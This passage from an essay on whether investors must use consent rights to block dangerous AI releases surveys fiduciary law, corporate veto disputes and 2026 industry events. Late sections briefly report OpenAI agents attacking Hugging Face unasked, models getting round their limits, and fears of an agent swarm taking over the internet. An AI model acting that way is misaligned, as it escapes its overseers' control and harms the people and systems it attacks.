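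The change applies to directors, so a fund that owns shares in a public benefit corporation doesn't gain a duty to use its veto, and its duty to its own clients stays the same.

That duty is stricter for some clients than for others. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, managers of private American pension plans must act solely in the members' interest and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits. The Supreme Court has read "benefits" to mean financial benefits. University endowments and charities have more freedom, because the rules in nearly every state let managers consider the institution's charitable purposes. Private partnerships have the most freedom. Delaware allows a partnership agreement to alter or remove most of the manager's fiduciary duties, so a venture fund and its clients could agree in advance that it may block dangerous releases at a loss. A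 pension plan could sign such an agreement only as far as its own legal duties allow.

### How blocking rights made one investor liable

A minority shareholder can owe duties to the other owners if it effectively controls the company. That happened at Basho Technologies, a database company that needed new money almost every year. Georgetown, an investment vehicle run by the lawyer Chester Davenport, first invested in 2011. By mid-2012 it could appoint two directors and held most of a class of preferred stock whose holders could veto any new shares ranking equal to or above theirs. Davenport told colleagues that Georgetown was now the company's "sole life line" for money.

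He used that position to keep other investors out. Georgetown refused a $10 million investment from one venture firm and drove off two more potential investors. It let in a fourth only after Basho had agreed to borrow from Georgetown, and it then delayed payments on the loan. When the company had nearly run out of cash, Georgetown allowed the board less than 20 hours to accept a new financing that gave Georgetown majority control. Basho never recovered, and its shares became worthless.

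The judge, Laster, found that Georgetown had controlled Basho for that financing, so Georgetown and Davenport had to prove that its terms were entirely fair. They failed, and he ordered them to pay $17,490,650 plus interest. He added $2,778,228 because they and a Georgetown employee on the board had gone on to run the company for Georgetown's benefit. The employee was also liable for that second amount. The state's highest court upheld the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2019).

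This ruling poses little risk to investors who want to block a release for safety reasons. Laster wrote that the consent right alone would not have made Georgetown a controller. He relied on the combination of vetoes, misinformation, threats, influence over the company's bankers and a withheld loan. He also noted that a veto over new shares matters much less at a company that can fund itself or borrow. Amendments passed in Delaware in March 2025 have since narrowed the rule. A shareholder that has no majority and can't appoint most of the board now counts as a controller only if it holds at least a third of the votes and has real managerial power. The fund in the worked example has 10%, so it would not count as one.

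The case still shows that an investor's motive can count against it. An investor that sells its own AI models would find it hard to prove that it blocked a rival's release only for safety. A fund that names the tests it wants and consents once the lab has run them is in a far stronger position than one that also demands cheaper shares.

### The British tests

British pension trustees have a clearer rule. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, concluded in 2014 that trustees should take account of anything financially material to the scheme. They may also act on a concern unrelated to returns if they have good reason to think that the members share it and the decision does not risk significant financial detriment to the scheme. The Commission advised trustees to focus on financial factors where members clearly disagree.

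The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose, as in the second view, that the veto costs the fund 2% of its assets. A pension scheme with 1% of its money in the fund would lose 0.02%, so a member with $200,000 saved would lose $40. That is hard to call significant, even though the fund as a whole would lose $500 million. The first condition is harder to meet. Most members would presumably share the concern that a product might kill a million people, but they could disagree about whether this model might.

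Charities have had more latitude since the High Court's 2022 ruling in *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission*. Two environmental charities wanted to drop investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement, although this would exclude a large part of the stock market, and the judge approved their policy. Under the ruling, trustees who reasonably think that an investment conflicts with their charity's purposes may exclude it after weighing the seriousness of the conflict against the likely financial loss. They may also consider whether they would lose donors. The judge told trustees to be careful about decisions on purely moral grounds, because supporters and beneficiaries may legitimately disagree. The Charity Commission, the regulator, revised its investment guidance in 2023 to reflect the ruling.

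Pension trustees gained nothing directly from the case, since a pension scheme's purpose is to pay pensions. But a medical charity with money in the fund could reasonably say that a release with a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people conflicts with its purpose, and it could accept a considerable loss to stop it. Both British tests came from decisions about which shares to own, so applying them to a veto over one release is an extension, though a natural one.

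### Norway's oil fund

Norway has publicly debated how much a fund's owners should give up for other people's sake. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Oil Fund, invests the country's oil income for present and future generations. The fund was worth about $2.3 trillion in October 2026, according to *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring* (Stenlund, 2026). Norges Bank, the central bank, manages it, and for years an independent Council on Ethics advised the bank on which companies to exclude.

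In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in the machinery maker Caterpillar, on the ethics advisers' recommendation, because Israel had used the company's bulldozers in Gaza. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*. Ministers then worried that the same reasoning might oblige the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which also worked for the Israeli government. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, feared that the Caterpillar sale had set a "template". Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) valued the technology shares at risk at up to $230 billion, about 11% of the fund.

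Parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend the exclusions on November 4, 2025, in a chamber of 169, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The minority Labour government won with conservative votes, while its usual allies on the left opposed the suspension.

The $230 billion in the headlines is the value of the shares, and selling them would have cost much less. The fund would have bought other investments with the proceeds, so the real cost would have been any fall in price during the sale plus whatever the technology shares earned beyond their replacements. If the technology shares had beaten the rest of the market by five percentage points a year, the fund would have given up $11.5 billion a year, which is still a large sum, about $2,000 for every Norwegian.

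The government's case was partly financial and partly political. Stoltenberg told parliament that the world had changed since the rules began. The Norwegian government's white paper *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) warned that other countries might see the fund as an arm of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly. Critics replied that the suspension rewarded companies for being large. NYU Stern's *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* argues that a large enough company is now effectively shielded from divestment whatever it does. It adds that the government seemed worried that problems with social media and AI would lead the council to recommend excluding more technology giants.

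A committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, published its proposals on October 15, 2026. The council would keep assessing companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would decide that instead, and would normally try to influence a company before excluding it, as NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) explains. The committee would also let the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons from allied countries.

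Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports that financial considerations could then override ethical ones. Amnesty International called the proposals the worst setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in 20 years, but Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party said the fund exists to secure the welfare of Norwegians' children and grandchildren. The government will consult before making its own proposal. Meanwhile, the temporary rules allow no exclusions on ethical grounds, according to the campaign group ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*.

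Norway is the strongest case for the fourth view because it meets Friedman's standard. Elected politicians both made and suspended the ethical rules, so no manager taxed anyone without authority. If Norges Bank had sold the technology shares after the vote, it would have overridden the owners' decision.

Preferring influence to exclusion also makes sense for AI, because an investor that has sold its stake can no longer veto decisions. But influence may achieve little without a credible threat of exclusion, which is a reason to keep that option available against even the largest companies.

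But the vote doesn't show that Norwegians were entitled to keep the money, because the people living where the bulldozers and cloud services were used had no say. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) quotes Fawzi Warsame, who leads Labour's youth organization, making the moral point about the nuclear proposal: "We can't rely on earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity."

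### What a mandate cannot permit

Suppose Bob, the owner of the Bugatti in Unger's example, employs a chauffeur, who has parked the car on the siding and sees the runaway train heading for the child. Bob's ownership of the car doesn't give the chauffeur a good reason to leave the switch alone. If Bob would have had to sacrifice the car, he couldn't have given the chauffeur permission to save it, since nobody can give someone else a permission he doesn't have.

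The same is true of the fund. If morality would require the clients to block the decision when they held the consent right themselves, their mandate can't release the manager from blocking it. If the loss is above the clients' own cost limit, they could refuse to block without doing wrong, or block anyway and deserve praise. The manager doesn't have the second option, because it would mean being generous with other people's savings, which is what Friedman objected to. A mandate can therefore forbid a sacrifice that would have been optional for the clients.

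The fourth view therefore protects clients from less than it first seems to. It appeals because pensioners would be paying for the manager's conscience, but each pensioner loses little because the loss is spread among so many. In the example above, about 12.5 million savers lose $40 each. On the second view, a loss of that size justifies only a low multiplier, so the savers, like the wealthy partners, would have to block even the release with a 1 in 1,000 risk, provided that rivals gain much of what the other shareholders lose. The case for refusing to block the release would be stronger if the fund's only client were a small charity with half its money in the lab.

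Friedman could answer that taking $40 from each of 12.5 million people without asking is still taking $500 million, and that people don't consent to a loss just because it is small. This is right about optional sacrifices, so a manager may not take $40 from each client for a cause he admires. But the answer fails when the sacrifice is obligatory, since a person who owes something has a weak complaint when his agent pays it.

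The harder problem is that clients may disagree with the manager about the danger. A manager who thinks the risk is 1 in 100 may have clients who think it is 1 in 100,000, and if they are right, they have no duty to lose money to block the decision. He has usually seen more evidence than they have, which counts in favor of his estimate. But he should be able to point to evidence a skeptical client would accept, such as safeguards that failed in the lab's own tests. If his estimate rests only on a general fear of AI, he is spending his clients' money on his own opinion.

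### Clients who would suffer the disaster

The clients are also members of the public, and a disaster could kill them or destroy their savings. The table is for the saver who loses $40 because of the veto. It values a life at $10 million and, in the last row, assumes that the disaster would permanently cut the saver's $200,000 by a fifth.

| What the veto is worth to the saver | 1 in 1,000 risk | 1 in 100 risk |
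|---|---|---|
| Lower chance of dying, with victims spread across the world | $0.31 | $3 |
| Lower chance of dying, if the saver and all the victims live in the United States | $7 | $74 |
| Savings protected | $10 | $100 |

At a 1 in 100 risk, the benefit to the saver's pension alone covers the cost of the veto, so a manager could block the release as an ordinary financial decision. The British test for non-financial concerns wouldn't apply, and even the strict American pension rule would arguably allow the veto. At 1 in 1,000, the saver loses more than he gains, and anyone who wanted to block the release would have to appeal to other people's interests. If the danger were human extinction, the veto would be worth $2,500 to the saver even at a 1 in 1,000 risk, and the break-even risk would be about 1 in 62,500.

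This result depends heavily on the invented 20% fall. Markets might recover within a few years, which would shrink the last row. Many savers also own shares in the lab's rivals, so they would get back some of the $40. Most importantly, a saver gains just as much if a different fund casts the veto and bears the loss. A manager who cared only about his clients would prefer that, so this argument supports an agreement among investors better than it supports acting alone.

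### Telling the clients, or resigning

A manager who thinks that a release is dangerous but that his mandate forbids a veto has less drastic options than breaking the mandate. The easiest is available only before he invests, when he can tell clients that the fund may refuse consent to a dangerous release, state the largest loss he would accept, and let them put their money elsewhere. A manager who raised billions to invest in AI labs without mentioning this possibility has a weaker claim that his mandate prevents him from refusing.

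Once the lab asks for consent, he should tell the clients what he has been asked to sign and request instructions. He may have to keep the test results confidential, but he can usually tell them that he has serious safety concerns and how much refusing would cost. If he says nothing, the clients can't release him from the mandate, and they may not learn what their money paid for until after a disaster.

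Friedman allows an executive to refuse to work for particular companies, or to leave his job, because he is then spending his own time and income. For the same reason, a manager may resign if his clients tell him to sign. Resigning keeps him out of the decision but probably doesn't stop the release, since his successor can sign. Resigning is enough if the clients were free to keep their money.

If the clients were obliged to block the decision, the manager does too little by resigning quietly. The lab can't sell the shares until somebody signs, so he can refuse to sign and leave the clients to replace him. Only his own loss then counts. If refusing costs him $10 million in future earnings, that is equivalent to one life, or ten lives at a multiplier of 10, far fewer than the 250 lives that the veto saves at a 1 in 1,000 risk. If the clients could recover the whole $500 million from him, he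 would be in the position of the ruined investor in the second view, and would have to refuse only at the 1 in 100 risk.

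## Fifth view: nothing is owed if the lab can get round the veto

On the fifth view, known as the futility argument, an investor has no duty to lose money on a veto the lab can get round, because the point of blocking a release is to prevent deaths and such a veto prevents none. On this view, the investor is like a manager who resigns rather than sign off on a dangerous release. He keeps his name off it but probably doesn't stop it, and many investors would say he lost his career for nothing.

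The worked example gave the veto an even chance of holding. Suppose instead that the lab has plenty of cash and good lawyers, so the chance is only 5%. If the release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected number of lives the veto saves falls from 250 to

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/20 = 25.

The fund still loses $500 million, so each expected life now costs it $20 million instead of $2 million.

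### How small a chance is too small

Singer's principle covers only harm that people have the power to prevent, so he could accept the futility argument if the veto were certain to fail and refusing would do no other good. In that case, he too would let the fund keep its money. The disagreement is about vetoes that will probably fail. A veto with a 5% chance of holding is still worth a tenth of what it would be worth with a 50% chance.

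The table gives the lowest chance of the veto holding at which the fund must use it. The figures are for the case where rivals gain what the lab's other shareholders lose.

| Chance that the release kills a million people | Fund's loss counts as 50 lives (no multiplier) | As 150 lives (multiplier of 3) | As 500 lives (multiplier of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | Never | Never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 100% |
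| 1 in 100 | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Investors tend to say that the lab will "probably" get round the veto. That may be a good enough answer when the risk is 1 in 1,000, but not when it is 1 in 100, because even a fund with a multiplier of 10 would then have to be more than 90% sure that its veto would fail.

A veto that is less likely to succeed may also cost less. If the lab can get round the veto in a week, its customers may hardly notice the dispute. If the lab then loses only 1% of its value, the fund loses $50 million, which counts as 5 lives, or 15 at a multiplier of 3. The fund would therefore have to try the veto even if it expected to save only 25 lives. An act that is both ruinously expensive and completely futile is rarer than the argument implies, although the Ben & Jerry's case shows that it can happen.

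### George and the keener chemist

The futility argument is closely related to the replaceability argument, that if one person refuses to do something, somebody else will do it anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He is in poor health, and his wife has to support him and their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without him, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

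If only the results count, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams disagreed. He held that each person is specially responsible for what he does himself, rather than what other people do, and that George can't be expected to set aside his deepest convictions just because taking the job would have better results.

The older chemist's argument would also excuse a fund for doing much more than standing aside. If another investor would buy the new shares, the fund might as well buy them and take the profit. If the lab could hire a consultant to falsify its safety tests, the fund might as well send its own engineers to do it. Hardly anyone would accept the second excuse, so an act isn't always permissible just because somebody else would do it.

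The argument seems to defeat a duty to assist, meaning a duty to prevent a harm that one isn't causing, because such a duty has no point if the attempt will fail. But it doesn't seem to defeat a duty not to take part in a harm, which applies whether or not the harm would happen anyway. A fund that signs enables the release, in Barry and Øverland's sense, so it can't justify signing merely by predicting that the lab would otherwise find another way.

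Williams's example is less helpful for deciding how much the fund must spend. George gives up a salary he has never had, while the fund gives up $500 million that it already counts as its own. George also does all that his reason requires by refusing. If the lab gets round the fund's refusal, the fund has still taken no part in the release, and spending another $50 million on a lawsuit makes sense only if the lawsuit might succeed.

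George is replaceable because the laboratory needs only one willing chemist. Money is replaceable for the same reason, so an investor who declines to put more into a lab can often say truthfully that another will. But unless the lab has a workaround, an investor who holds a consent right can stop the sale by refusing, because no one else's signature can replace theirs.

Replaceability is also an issue between labs. Fried and Reiter expect that if only one or two labs hold back for safety, the others will rush to take the profitable projects those labs abandon. They cite a February 2026 report that Anthropic would no longer pause work on potentially dangerous models if a competitor had released a comparable or better one.

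Whether a rival's model makes a veto futile depends on the danger. Blocking one release does little to stop a terrorist from getting help with a weapon if he can ask the rival's model instead. But if the model itself might get out of control, each release adds another chance of disaster, and blocking one removes that chance whatever the rival does.

### Three blocks that failed

The closest precedent for the fund's position is a dispute at Juniper Financial, a credit card company. The venture capital firm Benchmark invested $25 million in it in 2000. The next year the Canadian bank CIBC invested $145 million and took control. CIBC's shares ranked above the early investors' shares, but under its charter Juniper still needed the early investors' consent, by majority vote, to authorize or issue more shares ranking equal to or above theirs.

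In 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million by the end of July to satisfy its banking regulators, and only CIBC would provide it. Juniper first considered amending its charter to create the new shares. When it realized that the early investors could block this, it arranged to merge with an empty subsidiary instead. The merger would give Juniper a new charter that authorized the shares. The early investors' stake would fall from about 29% to 7%, and their claim on the proceeds of a sale or liquidation would fall from about $115 million to $15 million.

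Benchmark asked a Delaware court to stop the deal. Noble (2002), the judge in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, refused the day before the merger was due. In 1998, Delaware's highest court had told drafters that they could make such a vote cover mergers by adding words such as "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Juniper's clause on new shares had no such words. Noble accepted that the company would need the early investors' vote to issue the shares after the merger. But the charter let CIBC waive some of their votes, and Benchmark had not shown that this was probably one CIBC couldn't waive. He also thought that Juniper would suffer far more from losing the money than Benchmark would from losing its vote, since Benchmark would get almost nothing if Juniper went into liquidation.

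Noble ruled only on a temporary order. He refused it after a few days' consideration, but wrote that several of Benchmark's arguments were not easily dismissed. The case still became a standard warning, and Business Law Today uses "Benchmarked" as a verb for what happens to investors who leave out the phrase about mergers. Even a vote on mergers may not be enough. Juniper's early investors had one, but it did not apply to mergers with a wholly owned subsidiary.

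Unilever got round the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, which it owned, by giving away what they were trying to withhold. When it bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would hold nine of the eleven board seats and choose their own successors. These directors were to protect the brand and its social mission, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

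The directors refused to renew the Israeli license in 2021 because, according to Fried and Reiter, they wanted to end sales in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Israeli law does not allow a company to sell in Israel but refuse to sell in those territories. The licensee, Avi Zinger, sued. In June 2022, before his license had run out, Unilever settled by permanently transferring to him the rights he needed to run the business, including the Hebrew versions of the trademarks, so he no longer depended on renewal.

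Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value over a very short period around the announcement. But the company published disappointing results at about the same time, so nobody knows how much of the fall came from the boycott. New York State's pension fund also decided to sell its $111 million of Unilever shares, which is less damaging than it sounds because another investor buys the shares.

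Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.) They are right about the ice cream, but their conclusion leaves out what the directors won afterwards, which their paper also describes. The directors sued over the transfer, and Unilever settled in December 2022, promising two payments of $2.5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups. Under a later amendment, it agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. On paper, that is at least $25 million in return for dropping a challenge to a transfer Unilever had already made. The directors went back to court in 2024, claiming that Unilever had not kept its promises, which Unilever denied.

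OpenAI's board had far more formal power in 2023 than either Benchmark or the ice cream directors. It controlled the company outright, and investors had received a written warning that the mission took precedence over profit. On November 17 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit arm, learned of the decision only minutes beforehand.

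Pressure from investors and employees reversed Altman's dismissal without any need for a legal workaround. Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for his return, and Microsoft announced that it would hire him and colleagues to start a new research team. Then 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. One executive told the directors it could not be their duty to let the company die, and a director answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Within days the board gave in, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed Altman left.

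The episode is only partly about safety. Fried and Reiter think safety worries played at least some part in the dismissal, but Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The board was also removing a popular leader, and employees who would resign over that might accept three more months of testing. Still, the case shows that complete legal control may not be enough if the people who do the work can leave together. Microsoft, an investor, also helped the employees against the board, because its job offers made their threat to leave credible.

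### The signature OpenAI could not do without

A year later Microsoft had a veto of its own. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to restructure its for-profit arm and remove the cap on investors' returns, and the plan needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion by then, according to The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Holds Out on OpenAI Nonprofit Plan*. By May 2025 OpenAI had revised the plan, but Microsoft had still not agreed and was asking for protection for its investment.

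OpenAI could not wait indefinitely, because much of its next funding depended on the restructuring. In March 2025, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. According to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, the first payment was $10 billion. The second could reach $30 billion if OpenAI restructured by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026, but would otherwise be $10 billion. If Microsoft had held out past the deadline, OpenAI could have lost up to $20 billion, although Fortune (2025) reported that the company could have sought other investors to fill the gap.

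Microsoft agreed in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms:

- Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion.
- It could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.
- An independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, since some of Microsoft's other rights end at that point.
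- OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.
- Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI gained more freedom to develop products with other companies.

SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI and Microsoft then revised their agreement in July 2026, ending Microsoft's exclusive access to OpenAI's models, according to Malik (2026), *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*.

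Microsoft was protecting its own money, and none of the published terms delayed a model. But OpenAI also needed the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, then dropped the idea after talks with the attorneys general's offices and civic leaders. The attorneys general also insisted that the safety committee have the power to halt a release and that directors disregard investors on safety matters. They had legal powers that no shareholder has. Still, OpenAI accepted Microsoft's expensive commercial terms and the attorneys general's strict safety terms because it could not restructure without the agreement of all three.

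### What decides whether a veto holds

Some of the difference between these cases comes down to wording. Juniper's charter left open a merger with a subsidiary and let a bigger investor waive the smaller ones' votes. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors were responsible for the brand, but Unilever could still hand over the rights to it. A lab that needs consent to sell shares might likewise borrow the money, or move the model into an affiliated company that then releases it. An investor's lawyers should check that the veto covers all of these routes, since a fund that blocks only one leaves the others open.

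A lab with plenty of cash can ignore a veto over new shares, but a lab desperate for money is not always easy to block. Benchmark lost even though Juniper was desperate. CIBC was willing to pay without Benchmark's consent, whereas SoftBank would pay in full only after a restructuring that needed Microsoft's consent. An investor therefore has to find out whether the lab's other funders would go ahead without the investor's consent.

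A deadline can also help or hurt the investor. Juniper's deadline hurt Benchmark because the judge was reluctant to stop a rescue two weeks before the company would have fallen short of its regulators' requirements. Microsoft benefited from OpenAI's deadline because every month of bargaining put SoftBank's money at greater risk. An investor that objects months ahead gives the lab time to run the tests, but one that waits until the week the money is due will seem to be threatening to ruin the company.

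In its ruling on Juniper, the court quoted an earlier decision requiring judges to weigh the risk to the public as well as to the parties. Benchmark stood to lose only money. A fund that had refused consent for safety reasons could ask the court to consider the deaths the release might cause, which might shift the balance in its favor. The fund would need evidence that a judge could assess in a few days, and the argument is untested for an AI lab.

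Staff can defeat even a legally perfect veto. Fried and Reiter point out that engineers can take an abandoned project to another company or start their own, and they think this may deter OpenAI's present directors from holding back a model. The directors at Ben & Jerry's had the opposite problem, because all the employees answered to a chief executive Unilever had chosen. When the directors announced their decision in 2021, he had a statement added, against their wishes, that the company would stay in Israel.

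An investor is in a somewhat better position than either board, because it only has to withhold a signature and doesn't need the staff to do anything. But it does need them to stay, and they are more likely to stay if they share its worries about the model.

### What a veto can achieve even if it fails

Workarounds take time, so a veto can delay a release even if the lab eventually gets round it. Unilever completed its transfer to Zinger 11 months after the directors' announcement, and Juniper's merger came four months after CIBC first proposed its investment. The futility argument leaves out this delay. Under that argument, either the veto holds and the lab delays the release, or it fails and nothing changes.

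Suppose the fund's veto has only a 5% chance of holding, but getting round it takes the lab long enough for testers to do a tenth of the good that the full delay would have done. At a 1 in 1,000 risk, the full delay would save 500 lives. In the 95% of cases in which the veto fails, the short delay still saves 50, so the expected total is

5% × 500 + 95% × 50 = 72.5.

That is nearly three times the 25 lives counted under the futility argument, and more than the 50 that the fund's own loss is worth with no multiplier. The figure depends on somebody using the time. If the lab spends those weeks on lawyers and then releases the model with the same flaws, the delay has only postponed the danger, except that hospitals or software companies may have had longer to prepare.

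A refusal also informs regulators and other shareholders. They may not know what the safety tests found, but they can see that an investor was willing to lose $500 million, which is harder to ignore than a letter of concern. If there were a 5% chance that this would lead a regulator to impose the same delay after the veto failed, the refusal would save about 24 more lives on average.

This benefit is easy to exaggerate, because there are cheaper ways to raise an alarm. If a private warning to the regulator would work as well as a veto, the fund has to give the warning but needn't also lose $500 million. To work as an alarm, a veto must also come with reasons. OpenAI's directors accused Altman of a lack of candor but gave few details, so employees who might have sympathized with a safety concern had little information to judge by.

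A more basic problem with the futility argument is that it relies on a prediction the fund has a motive to believe. If the fund is convinced that the lab will get round its veto, it can sign, keep its $500 million and feel that it had no choice. The lab has a motive to encourage this belief, since the fund may then sign even if no workaround exists.

The fund can check the prediction fairly easily. Its lawyers can find out whether the consent right covers mergers, borrowing and transfers to affiliates. It can ask the lab how long its cash will last, and ask the other investors whether they would pay without its consent. It can also tell the founders privately that it won't sign until certain tests are done. If they respond by offering a shorter list of tests, they are probably less sure of their workaround than they claimed.

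The known cases probably make vetoes look weaker than they are. A veto that fails in public leads to a lawsuit or a crisis that professors write about, but one that works may leave no trace, because founders who know an investor will refuse may never make the proposal. Juniper first planned to amend its charter but gave that up without a vote. If it had had no merger to fall back on, it would have had to bargain with Benchmark, and there would have been no famous ruling.

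Investors who rely on the futility argument can also make it come true. If every fund signs because it expects the lab to have a workaround, no lab has to find one, and nobody learns how often labs could have.

None of this helps when the evidence does suggest that the veto would fail. Suppose the lab has enough cash for the release, the fund's lawyers agree that the consent right doesn't cover it, and regulators already have the test results. The fund then has no duty to start a public fight that it will lose. It should still refuse to sign anything that would help the release, for George's reason, but refusing will probably cost it much less than the fight would.

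### Whether a failed veto makes a lab less safe

A failed veto could also make a lab less safe. Fried and Reiter argue that this may well have happened at OpenAI. After the crisis, Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had tried to remove him were gone. Researchers with a reputation for caring most about safety, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies.

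The evidence for this is mixed. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, though Sutskever had helped to remove him, so they can't have left simply because the board lost. OpenAI has also gained some safeguards since 2023, including the terms the attorneys general required. In September 2026 its foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, to its board. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would be more or less careful today if the directors had not removed Altman.

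The loss of influence is clearer at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025, and the new parent company imposed a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which disqualified the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court, but for now they have no say over the company's mission.

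The worked example shows how much this objection should count. With a 1 in 1,000 risk, the release kills 1,000 people on average, and a veto with a 5% chance of holding saves 25 of them. If a failed veto drove away safety staff and made the release 2.6% more dangerous, the 95% chance of failure would add about 25 deaths on average, cancelling the benefit. If the veto had a 50% chance of holding, a failure would have to make the release 50% more dangerous to cancel the benefit.

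So the objection is serious when a veto is unlikely to succeed, but weak when it has even odds. Nobody can measure an increase in risk as small as 2.6%, and a failed veto could make a lab more careful, because its managers would want to avoid another fight. Unilever, for example, made promises to the directors it had defeated. An investor with a very weak veto should therefore usually prefer a warning or a private condition to a public confrontation.

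How an investor objects probably matters as much as whether it wins. OpenAI's directors gave their biggest investor a few minutes' notice and offered the staff no way to resolve the dispute except for the board to give in. If a fund asks for six weeks of named tests and promises to sign when they are finished, employees have little reason to walk out. The lab may also decide that running the tests is quicker than arranging a merger.

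## How much stopping has cost investors so far

The worked example assumes that trying to block a release cuts a lab's value by 10%. The five views disagree partly because their supporters expect different losses. Someone who expects a delay to cost 3% may find even Singer's strong principle bearable, while someone who expects 30% will want a limit on how much an investor must lose. In 2026 several labs slowed down, paused work or turned away business for reasons of safety or principle, which provides some evidence about the real figure.

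The labs made all of these decisions themselves, so they are only a rough guide to what an investor's veto would cost. A lab that pauses by choice doesn't look for a workaround, and its staff have less reason to leave, so a voluntary pause is probably cheaper than one an investor imposes. But OpenAI paused only after its models had got round the limits on them, and those accidents caused part of its losses. If an investor had insisted on better tests beforehand, the company might have lost less.

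### The September calls to slow down

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that labs should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other big labs responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI lab, wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed soon afterwards. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

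*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. The first is that AI now helps build its own successors, which could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control AI. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

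Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first on its own, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second, common standards and speed limits for labs in democratic countries, requires the other labs to agree and governments to remove some legal obstacles. The third requires an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei also says that pacing does not mean halting training, and that a coordinated version would preserve the labs' commercial advantage. Nobody stopped anything that Saturday, so when markets opened on Monday, investors were reacting to the prospect of a slower industry.

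If every lab slows down, no lab loses customers to a faster rival. But the whole industry may earn less and buy fewer chips, so owning shares in rival labs protects an investor less than it would after a veto at one lab.

### SoftBank's shares and SoftBank's debts

OpenAI is private, so the market's opinion of it shows mainly in the shares of SoftBank, one of its largest investors, whose 2025 funding depended partly on OpenAI's restructuring. On Monday, September 14, SoftBank fell by as much as 13% in Tokyo, its steepest drop since July 17, according to Stanciuc (2026), *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*. AI stocks fell worldwide, chipmakers the most. Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) also attributes the day's losses to the labs' warnings.

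SoftBank had risen 22% in the five trading days before the fall, according to the German report *SoftBank-Aktie -14%* (2026). So even at Monday's low, the shares were about 6% higher than a week earlier (1.22 × 0.87 = 1.06).

News about SoftBank's debts also came out that day. Bloomberg reported that it had secured a two-year loan of $11.87 billion to invest in OpenAI, more than the $10 billion it had sought. A few weeks before it began seeking that loan, it had borrowed another $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. It was about to repay the last $25.9 billion of an earlier loan, and was meeting investors in New York about selling junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrower is risky. Stanciuc puts its borrowing for the year at about $37 billion, including the new loan. An investor who sold SoftBank on Monday might have been worried about slower AI development, the debt, or both.

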